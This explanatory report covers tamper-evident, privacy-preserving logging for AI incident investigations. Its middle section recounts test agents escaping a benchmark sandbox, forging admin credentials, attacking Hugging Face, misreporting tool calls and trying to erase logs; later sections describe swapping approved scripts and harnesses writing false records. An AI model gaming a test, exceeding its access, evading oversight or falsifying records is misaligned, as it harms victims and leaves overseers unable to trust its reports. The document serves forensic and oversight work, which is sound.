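# Tamper-evident and privacy-preserving logs for investigating AI incidents

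## What a log must prove, and the cryptography it rests on

A tamper-evident log is a list of events in which nobody can later change, delete or insert an entry without leaving a trace that a checker can find. AI companies particularly need one because the company that runs a model, the operator, usually keeps the only full account of what the model did. After an accident or an attack, the investigator (whichever outside party checks the operator's claims) has to work from the operator's own records. A record is one logged event, such as a request to a model, a tool call through which the model acted on another computer, or the start of a training job.

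The operator of an AI system may be at fault in an incident, which gives it a motive to alter its records. Those records also contain customers' prompts, documents and source code, which the operator has a duty to keep confidential. If an investigator copies everything, people who had no part in the incident lose their privacy, but an operator that chooses what to show could leave out evidence against itself.

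Lawmakers have started to require logs without specifying what the logs must prove. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) says that this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in its Annex I, and that the article does not specify which records would settle any given claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the broader aim that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify the actions of an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) during and after a run.

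### The case of Lab A

In a hypothetical case, a company called Lab A serves one billion model requests a day. A power company reports that somebody sent intrusion commands to its control systems at 02:14 UTC on 3 March, from a network address that Lab A's agents use. If requests arrive at an even rate, Lab A handled about 694,000 of them in that minute.

An investigator would ask whether Lab A's model sent these commands and who, if anyone, instructed it to, which could be a customer, an employee, or a thief using a stolen account. They would also ask whether Lab A has left anything out. Good answers depend on five properties of the log, and a log can have some of them without the others.

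| Property | Meaning | A failure in the Lab A case |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered a record since its writing | On 4 March an engineer deletes the 02:14 tool call |
| Completeness | Every event that belongs in the log has a record | The commands went out from a test system that Lab A never connected to the log |
| Fidelity | The record describes what really happened at the time of writing | The logging software writes "read status page" for a call that opened a circuit breaker |
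| Authorship | A checker can tell which party or program wrote the record | The agent can use the logging key, and writes its own entry stating that a customer approved the command |
| Confidentiality | A check reveals no more than the question needs | To show one tool call, Lab A hands over all 694,000 requests, a hospital's patient notes among them |

### Hashes and signatures

Cryptography is strongest at protecting integrity. The basic tool is the hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length value (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same input always gives the same value, but changing one letter gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its hash value if the function is sound, or to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same value. So if Lab A hashes its 02:14 record and gives the hash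 to an outsider that night, it cannot pass off a different record as the original in April. A hash chain protects a whole log by including each entry's hash in the next entry, so that an edit breaks the links after it. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top value changes if any record beneath it changes, does the same with much shorter proofs.

Digital signatures help establish who wrote a record. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that someone holding the private key signed the exact bytes of the record, but investigators need other evidence to establish who had access to the private key at the time.

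Kao (2026) combines hashing and signatures in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*. An event E has k fields, such as its time, account, input and output. The operator encodes each field as bytes, hashes each encoding separately, and signs the list of k hashes. One signed item can pass as evidence for two different events only if at least one field differs between them but has the same hash in both, which is a collision. Kao, who works for a company in this business, uses this to show that the chance of such cheating is at most k times the chance of finding a collision in the hash function. Forging an item for an event that the operator never signed requires either a collision or a forged signature.

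These guarantees are strong but narrow. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, shows their limits by defining log integrity as a game. The attacker receives the complete log and may change, delete, insert, reorder or truncate records. The attacker wins if the altered log still verifies against a final hash that somebody signed or stored elsewhere, which should almost never happen. But the game assumes that a trusted component created the records correctly. It does not guarantee that every event was recorded or that the records stay secret.

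In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails. They used the harness of a coding agent called aider, which is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and also keeps the log. They added a hash chain to the log and then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. A stronger hash function would have made no difference, because cryptography applied after writing protects the log as written, whether or not it is accurate.

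Records can also be incomplete without anyone falsifying them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that Dai and colleagues ran without modification, rejects any model reply that makes several tool calls at once, and then records neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or one similar to it left content missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs driven by GPT-5.5. At Lab A, a gap like that could leave out the rejected command that showed what the agent was attempting.

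Careful reading does not make up for this. When the same researchers altered 115 records in one place each, an examiner built on Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Human annotators, three to a copy and deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. (The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not pick them out side by side, so the rates apply to skilled forgeries and not to clumsy ones.)

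*SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion detection systems handle time, notes that even secure logging can lose an event after it happens but before the log commits to it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compliance guides therefore call for operators to create the record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it when the job ends.

### Why a denial is harder to prove than an accusation

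Suppose Lab A answers the power company, "None of our models sent these commands." A single authentic record of a matching command would disprove this, but the lab can't prove it by producing intact records, however many it has.

Zhao proves a general version of this using two histories that produce the same log. In Lab A's case, its agents sent nothing to the power company in one history, while in the other an agent sent it something and Lab A omitted the record. Every signature and link in the chain verifies in both. An investigator who reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both histories, and a definite verdict would be wrong in one of them, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Even an innocent Lab A cannot be cleared unless a record written by someone else would have shown the missing event had it happened.

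In Zhao's teaching example, an agent's signed, chained log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged path, but the log may also have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account, so the mismatch alone does not prove that the agent did anything wrong. In another version of the example, the firm has lost an hour of its authorisation log. Zhao advises reporting the loss as a record-keeping failure rather than treating it as proof of a violation, since an authorisation missing from the log may still have been given.

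The gateway in that example belongs to the same firm as the agent. Zhao's proofs assume that the team under audit cannot alter what the gateway writes, which is reasonable when the suspect is the agent or the team that runs it. When the suspect is the whole firm, the assumption fails, and an independent record has to come from outside it, such as from the power company's firewall or a network carrier.

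### Who might tamper

The first question about any log is whom it has to withstand. The operator is the hardest case because it controls the machines, the keys and the staff. *Traceable World State* (2026), a logging design for robots, notes that an attacker who can replace the full log and all external checkpoints can calculate a new chain that is consistent from end to end. Such logs are therefore tamper-evident, not tamper-proof, and someone other than Lab A has to hold a recent hash of Lab A's log.

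An insider, such as an engineer with administrator rights, may act without the company's knowledge, and many systems would do little to stop them from altering the log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs from level 0, where anyone can edit an entry undetected, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs at level 3. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. *Hearsay* audited sixteen agent frameworks and found much the same. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the agent's own software writes.

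An outside intruder may take over the logging machine. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) assumes an attacker who can modify stored logs at will, delete the most recent entries or insert forged ones. Its system, XLog, lets an auditor detect this and still identify the unaltered entries from before the first change. A much older scheme by Schneier and Kelsey also protects entries written before the break-in. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) points out that the scheme doesn't define which events should have produced a record, so someone has to specify that separately.

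The AI agent is also a possible suspect, since OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents often record their own approvals. In Zhao's teaching example, the agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email, but the authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, holds no permission for it. The confirmation proves only that the interface logged an event under that user's account. If Lab A's 02:14 record carries the note "customer approved", the investigator needs to know which program wrote the note and whether the agent could write there.

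### Fixing a record without showing it

Lab A could satisfy everyone about its log's integrity by publishing the log every night, but its customers would leave. It needs to commit to each record now and reveal it later, if ever, to as few people as possible. Publishing a hash of each record doesn't keep the data private if it has few possible values. Nobody can reverse the hash, but anyone can hash every possible value and look for a match.

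An IP address is a number that identifies a machine on the internet. The older and still common form, IPv4, has 2<sup>32</sup> possible values, about 4.3 billion. If Lab A publishes the SHA-256 hash of a customer's IPv4 address, a competitor can recover the address by hashing 0.0.0.0, then 0.0.0.1, and so on until a result matches. An RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computes about 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second in the benchmark reported in Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*. At that speed, the competitor can try every IPv4 address in about 0.16 seconds.

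This attack has been known since at least 2012, when Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, described it in an FTC post about hashed Social Security numbers. He noted that an analyst could even hash every possible number in advance, at most a billion of them, and then look up the number behind any given hash. In 2024 FTC staff repeated the warning, with IP addresses among their examples. They added that a hash can expose a person even when nobody reverses it, because the same address always produces the same hash, so anyone who sees the hashes can follow one customer from record to record.

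The remedy is to hash the record together with a secret random value, the salt:

C = H(salt || record)

H is the hash function, || means that one string follows the other, and C is the commitment. Lab A publishes C on 3 March. In April it gives the salt and the record to the investigator, who hashes them and compares the result with C. Lab A cannot present a different record, because that would take a collision. Nobody could have guessed the record in the meantime, because a guesser has to find the salt as well. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics* gives the usual requirements for a salt: it must be unpredictable, at least 128 bits long and never reused. The same graphics card would need about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> years to test a single candidate address against every 128-bit salt.

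"Salt" is a slightly misleading word for this, because in password storage the salt is commonly stored in the open beside the hash. There it stops an attacker from preparing a table in advance, but not from guessing one value at a time. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky raised this objection under Felten's post, and Felten conceded the word but kept his point that the added value protects the data only as long as it stays secret.

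Reusing a salt is an easy mistake to make. If Lab A used one salt for its whole log, opening one record for the power company would let the company guess all the others. RFC 9901, an IETF standard for digital credentials, goes further and salts each field separately, so that the holder can reveal a person's country and keep the birth date hidden. It also recommends adding decoy hashes where the number of fields would itself reveal something. Kao's basic construction hashes a fixed encoding of each field with no salt, so an account number in it stays guessable unless the operator adds a secret random value to the event.

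Lab A can refuse to open a commitment, or say that it has lost the salt. But the investigator then knows that a record exists at that place in the log and that Lab A has not produced it, which is more than the investigator would learn if Lab A had deleted an ordinary file.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner. It can also issue an attestation, a hardware-signed report identifying the code the machine loaded. Lab A could use an attestation to show that it ran the agreed logging program.

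A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Lab A could use one to prove that no committed record contains a given command, without opening any of the records. Cryptographic tools already exist for separate stages of AI work, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) calls for research on linking these tools efficiently across stages.

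### Three audiences

Lab A needs more or less of this depending on who is asking. The power company, like any victim or customer, wants to know whether the intruder came through Lab A and whether its own systems are still exposed. It can compare Lab A's records with its own firewall records, and a commitment from the night of the attack, along with one opened record, might be enough.

A domestic regulator or a court needs more, because it may have to rule against Lab A or clear it. It can also order Lab A to produce documents, question engineers under oath and punish lies, so it does not have to rely on cryptography alone. Harack (2026) judges in *AI Verification* that schemes centred on confidential computing (running work inside TEEs) are probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models.

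Suppose instead that the power company is in a rival government's territory, and that government suspects a state attack, with Lab A acting on orders. The rival government cannot summon Lab A's engineers, and it has to consider that Lab A's own government may have helped to falsify the keys, the hardware and the testimony. Harack warns that the designers of confidential computing did not build it to withstand great powers, and that it might be foolhardy to bet on current versions against a competent cyber state. He proposes instead that the suspect's hardware produce commitments in a way the other side can trust, and that both sides check them later in a neutral data centre they oversee together. The accuser also needs to keep its tests secret there, because they may reveal what it knows, and a suspect who learned them in advance could prepare for them. Harack expects a more complete system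 of this kind to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

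## What investigators could and could not establish after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, though nobody had told them to. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have since each published an account. They worked from different records, so the incident is a good test of how much investigators can establish from each kind.

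The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a specific flaw. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. Some tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, and found a route through it to the internet. There they found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the programs that process datasets) and copied four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning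 and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

### A week to find the attacker

OpenAI learned of its part in the attack seven days after it ended. The sequence below comes from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags suspicious network scanning. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
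| 5 July | OpenAI finds that somebody has taken administrator control of Artifactory. It rebuilds the system and resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 9 to 13 July | The agents carry out the campaign, first reaching Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says that it does not know which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder has touched OpenAI's data |
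| 19 July | At 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual account activity in its research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside, and alerts Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

By 19 July the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and this activity, not the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alert that day. While tracing it, responders preserved files from an account on an outside storage service and found Hugging Face credentials in them. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found the storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory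 server.

So the attribution came from two companies comparing their evidence. Hugging Face had clues that pointed to OpenAI, but when it disclosed the attack it had not yet determined whether the agents ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one (which anyone can download and run). The agents had also worked through someone else's hijacked machine. If the agents in the Lab A case had done the same, the network address in the power company's records would have led the company to the wrong firm.

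A tamper-evident log would have done little to help OpenAI act on the earlier warnings. OpenAI had records of the message board in June, and its staff read them. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now runs on its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the outside investigators' remit did not include testing its safeguards.

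### What Hugging Face rebuilt from outside

Hugging Face worked from two sets of logs. Its own logs covered its dataset workers, its public API and the compromised software containers. The second set was some of the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face staff retrieved while shutting the intruders out. These came from the sandbox the agents had launched the attack from, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

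On 27 July, Hugging Face published its reconstruction of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters and matched against its platform logs. Fortune (2026), drawing on the company's account, reported that most of the actions failed.

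The agents had encrypted many of their commands and split them into pieces. Hugging Face first tried to decipher the commands with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they did not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company again.

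Hugging Face recovered records of 17,600 actions, but the agents may have taken more. They had administrator rights on the launchpad and could have deleted or changed its logs before anyone copied them. Commands that reached Hugging Face's servers should also have left traces in the company's own logs, which provided a partial check. Hugging Face had no similar records to compare for actions that never reached its servers.

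An unrelated security vendor held a third record, because its automatic monitoring had copied two of the public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article that also appears on the site of the security firm HiddenLayer, lists 544 objects, of which the monitoring retrieved 510. The agents uploaded the objects over a little more than eight and a half hours, beginning just after 17:00 UTC on 11 July. This covers a small part of the campaign, which lasted about 108 hours, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face controlled the copy, and the agents couldn't have altered it afterwards.

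These records match OpenAI's internal records on when the attack peaked. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the 17,613 actions the company counted, shows a spike on 11 July, the same day the agents' message traffic in OpenAI's systems peaked.

The outside evidence was much weaker on who had acted and why. Hugging Face's summary describes a single agent trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Only OpenAI's internal records showed that there had been hundreds of agents, and those records also cast doubt on the motive.

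### What six days at OpenAI added

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, starting on 29 July. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). It also gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board. The entries, mostly fragments of files, made up over 70,000 distinct messages and files. The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly.

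With both datasets, investigators could trace a message to the agent that wrote it and read that agent's written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer key was less useful to them. OpenAI had the same transcripts and more, but its report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The agents may well have had both aims, and even a full record of their written reasoning has allowed both interpretations.

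The agents themselves could not be sure who had written a message, because anyone could post to the board under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and some agents then began signing their messages. By the end of that day at least 19 had published public keys, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but only the agent's own claim connected the key to a name. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

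### Gaps that better records would have closed

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct these within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them instead, and OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls so that the investigators could check their method. At least some exact times therefore existed, but they were hard to recover for millions of lines of text. A signed time on every record would have removed most of this work. An operator can set its own clock wrong, but if a witness (an outside party that stores hashes of the log as it grows) had received a hash covering a record at 16:10, nobody could have written that record later.

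A more serious weakness of the message board copy is that agents may have been able to edit or delete messages before OpenAI made it on 20 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents forged administrator credentials for Artifactory on 13 July, which could have given them that access, and other agents did the same on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to change or remove messages but saw none succeed. They think it unlikely that anyone altered the board in a way that matters, but they can't rule it out because they had no transcripts from the later break-in.

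If a witness had held a hash of the board from 12 July, investigators could have used it to determine whether anything posted before then had been changed. But someone would have had to decide to log the board, and few engineers would have thought to preserve it as evidence, because the agents wrote their messages as folder names in a package store.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise, but hashes would also have let them check. If OpenAI had given an outside party a hash of each transcript when the run ended, the check would have taken minutes.

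Investigators also had to trust OpenAI's selection of transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed an agent that used the board but took no part in the break-in. After the investigators objected that the data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search for the board's location and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier ones. This was a much better sample, but OpenAI still ran the search. With a committed list of every run, an outsider could have checked that no matching transcript was missing. OpenAI redacted more exact figures, so the public knows only that it launched at least tens of thousands of agents.

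At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but they don't know which. An ordinary job log recording what ended each run would be enough to identify it, and the log would need a cryptographic signature only if someone doubted it.

### Gaps that signatures would leave open

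Most of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers reset during the runs and wiped recent history. If the records had been numbered and witnessed, investigators could have spotted each gap from a jump in the numbering, such as from entry 400 to entry 460. They could have recovered the missing entries only if a copy had left the container before the reset. Wijk and colleagues note that an agent that deliberately caused a reset could have removed the evidence of its own success, though they doubt that any agent managed this by 13 July.

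To estimate how much of the agents' activity on the board their transcripts covered, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90%. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of about six percentage points either way. The estimate also leaves out conversations held elsewhere, which a log of the board can't measure, however well protected it is. Agents passed messages through other parts of Artifactory, and some shared files through an outside service or through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the messages sent through Artifactory, and the investigators' scans suggest that little traffic went outside it.

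The investigators also found that over 7% of the transcripts misreported some of the agents' tool calls. Every case they identified was a small and obvious test. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but they accept that these would be harder to detect. OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, writing that none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

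Both statements could be true. OpenAI may mean that no agent edited a stored log after the event. Redwood Research agrees, as far as its evidence goes. Agents changed some logs they could reach, but the transcripts didn't come from those logs, and the team saw no successful edit of the transcripts' source between 7 and 13 July. Alternatively, OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different record from the one it gave the investigators. If neither explanation is right, OpenAI's statement is wrong. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing theirs, so they couldn't ask about it.

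If OpenAI was referring to later edits, its logs had integrity but lacked fidelity. Signing them would not have helped, just as the hash chain did not detect the false records in the test by Dai and colleagues. The remedy is to record tool calls somewhere the agent can't reach.

Better logs would not have made the transcripts easier to read. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too much for three people to read in six days. The team gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and paid for it with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the team sometimes took a while to notice their mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of the data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had submitted malicious code to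 Hugging Face under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught one. Using another company's model would have eased this worry, although Hugging Face's experience suggests that that model's safety filters might have blocked the work.

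### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had built in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its internal investigation. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of Artifactory on 6 July, and they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps between that transcript and the rebuild.

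OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It used this right to limit direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, and to withhold details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators kept one protection, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text doesn't acknowledge. In it, they say that OpenAI had not. Readers can't check this, but a false statement would damage the investigators' reputation.

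One objection to the investigation is that OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the period, supplied the evidence and edited the result. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this, writing that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and that they knew a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators in. They say these concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims. They defend the arrangement by pointing out that OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still running, answered their questions readily and kept supplying data they asked for. They took no payment apart from the credits, and hope the exercise will set a precedent.

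The way the visits went gives the team's findings some support. The initial plan was for a single two-day visit, but when the team raised questions about the data in its early drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a far more complete set. Some of the published findings are awkward for the company, such as the misreported tool calls. The team could also compare the transcripts of the attack with Hugging Face's account, and they fit its report that it cut the agents off on 13 July. But the team had no outside source to check its conclusions about what the agents were thinking, because every transcript came from OpenAI.

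All of this depended on OpenAI's consent. Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In a prosecution, a court could at least order OpenAI to produce records, so investigators would not need an invitation. He also thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. In that case, American investigators might have had only Hugging Face's logs, the files from the launchpad and the vendor's copy of two repositories.

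## Choosing what to record and where to record it

The investigators at OpenAI lacked details that would have been easy to record at the time, such as when each action happened and what shut down a large share of the agents at once. Nobody can add such details after an incident, so Lab A has to decide what to log before it knows what anyone will ask.

### A record of one request

The table shows a record that Lab A could keep for the request behind the 02:14 command. Three of its fields describe the model's set-up. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. The system prompt is the standing instruction that the model receives before the customer's text. Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses each token, and the random seed fixes the outcome of the random draws.

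| Field | Lab A's entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 02:14:07.318 UTC | Could this request have caused the command that reached the power company? |
| Sequence number | 93,140,254 that day | Is a neighbouring record missing? |
| Account pseudonym | A random label, with the customer's name in a separate, restricted file | Which account sent the request, and what else did it send? |
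| Hash of the weights | 256 bits | Which model answered? |
| Hash of the system prompt | 256 bits | What standing instructions did the model have? |
| Sampling settings and seed | Temperature 0.7, seed 1182 | Could someone run the request again and compare the results? |
| Input and output tokens | Salted hashes, with the encrypted tokens in separate storage | What did the customer ask for, and what did the model reply? |
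| Tool call and result | The exact command, its target and the bytes that came back | What did the model do to the power company, and did it work? |
| Human approval | The approver, the time and a hash of the approved command | Did a person authorise this command? |

Lab A should log the tokens as well as the readable text, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way, and a rerun needs the exact input.

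Several of these fields are only as reliable as the program that fills them in. Hashing hundreds of gigabytes of weights for every request would take too long, so the server would hash them once when it loads them and copy the value into each record. If someone swapped the weights afterwards, later records would contain the wrong hash. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that signs a record of each decision to allow or block a request. The prototype does not check the model name, user or time supplied by the calling program, so it signs whatever the caller claimed, true or false.

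The approval field needs particular care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* showed that a note reading "customer approved" proves little. A real approval can also be attached to the wrong action. The first version of the system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tied each approval to a description of the action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless script, then swap in another and run that. Two of seven such swaps deleted a test file. After the system tied approvals to a hash of the exact bytes to be executed, none of the seven ran. Agents could also reuse old approvals until the system made each one valid for a single use.

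*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss many serious failures, because such failures often come from confusion over who had delegated what and who was overseeing it. Lab A could capture some of these failures by logging what its approval screen displayed and which approval requests nobody answered.

It is harder to decide how much of the customer's text to keep. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a record format that requires a hash of each prompt and forbids storing the original. This stops the log from becoming a collection of harmful or private material, but an investigator who has only a hash can only test guesses at the prompt. Outsiders could test guesses too, because the format does not require a salt. Kamimura suggests access controls, rate limits and limited retention as defences.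 Keeping salted hashes in the log and the encrypted text elsewhere would protect customers better and still let Lab A produce the 02:14 prompt.

### A record of one training job

A request record shows which model answered, but not how Lab A made it. If the 02:14 model turned out to be unusually good at attacking power equipment, investigators would want to know whether somebody had trained it for that or removed its safety training.

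| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Run number, and the person or program that started the run | Who ordered this training? |
| Start and end times, and what ended the run | Did it finish, crash or get stopped, and by whom? |
| Hash of the starting weights | Which earlier model did Lab A build on? |
| Hashes of the code and settings | What procedure did the machines follow? |
| Identifier and hash of each dataset | What did the model learn from? |
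| Random seeds | Could someone repeat part of the run? |
| List of machines and processors | Does the job account for the computing power in use? |
| Hash of each saved copy of the weights, with its time | Which models came out of this run, and when? |

The hash of the weights connects the two kinds of record. An investigator can take the hash from the 02:14 request, find the training run that produced those weights, and then trace that run's starting weights to the run before. Existing machine learning tools can record most of these fields. *Record-Keeping*, an engineers' guide to the EU's logging rules, recommends experiment tracking to trace a model back to its training data, unique identifiers for dataset versions, and a run identifier for reconstructing how a team produced the model. These tools are meant to help engineers repeat their own work, so they generally let the same engineers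 edit the entries.

### Where the recorder sits

Lab A could collect these fields at several points between the customer and the outside world, and each point gives a different view.

| Place | What it captures | What it misses | Who could alter its records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | Model replies, tool calls and approvals, with the context that explains them | Anything the software drops, and anything that happens outside it | Lab A's engineers, and the agent if it can write to the software's files |
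| At the tool executor, a separate program that runs the agent's commands | The exact command and its result | Replies that led to no command, and what a script does after it starts | Lab A's engineers, and anyone who takes over the executor |
| At the API gateway, the server that receives customers' requests | The account, the time, the request and the reply, for every customer | Internal jobs that reach the model directly, and anything tools do on customers' own computers | Lab A's gateway staff |
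| In the operating system, or in the hypervisor (the layer that runs several virtual machines on one computer) | Programs started, files opened and connections made | The prompt and the account behind an action, and usually the content of encrypted traffic | Administrators of the machine, including a cloud company's if Lab A rents it |

A recorder inside the agent's software is the easiest to install. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes Brian Kuan's free Python package halo-record, which needs one added line of code. The package writes a log entry for each tool call, model call, data access or approval, and links the entries in a hash chain. It keeps hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw values. It redacts by matching common patterns of passwords and personal data, so it could miss an unusual secret. Anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission.

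But Dai and colleagues made an agent's harness, recording from this same position, write false records that passed every check. A recorder at the tool executor would catch some of these false records, because it receives the command that actually runs. Indirect actions would still be hard to trace. Suppose the 02:14 command came from a script that the agent had started at 01:14. The executor's log would show the script starting, but only the operating system's log would show the 02:14 connection to the power company, and that log could not identify the customer.

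Lab A therefore needs records from more than one place, linked by a shared request number. The records will be more convincing if different teams hold them, since one engineer would then have trouble altering them all consistently. Dividing them this way does little to stop the company itself from altering them, because it employs all the teams. An outside comparison, such as a network tap, would still be necessary.

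### An old rule for monitors

Three requirements from James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force help to compare these positions. Anderson wrote that a mechanism controlling access to data must be tamperproof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Unlike the monitor Anderson had in mind, a recorder need not be able to block actions, but it also fails if someone can tamper with it, if actions can bypass it, or if it is too large to analyse and test completely.

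A recorder is tamperproof only if the agent under investigation cannot write to it. *Separation of Duties* keeps its log outside the area the agent may write to and relies on a sandbox to enforce the boundary. In tests on the real sandbox, one of 66 attacks deleted a file outside the agent's workspace without warning. The sandbox blocked such deletions on the drive that held the workspace but allowed them on another drive, so the attack could also have deleted a log stored there.

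A recorder is always invoked if no action can bypass it. An agent that can run commands can usually bypass a recorder in its own software by starting a program that the software doesn't record. A gateway works well for paying customers, but Lab A's own researchers may have a direct route to the model. The operating system is the hardest to bypass, because every program on the machine has to go through it to open a file or a connection.

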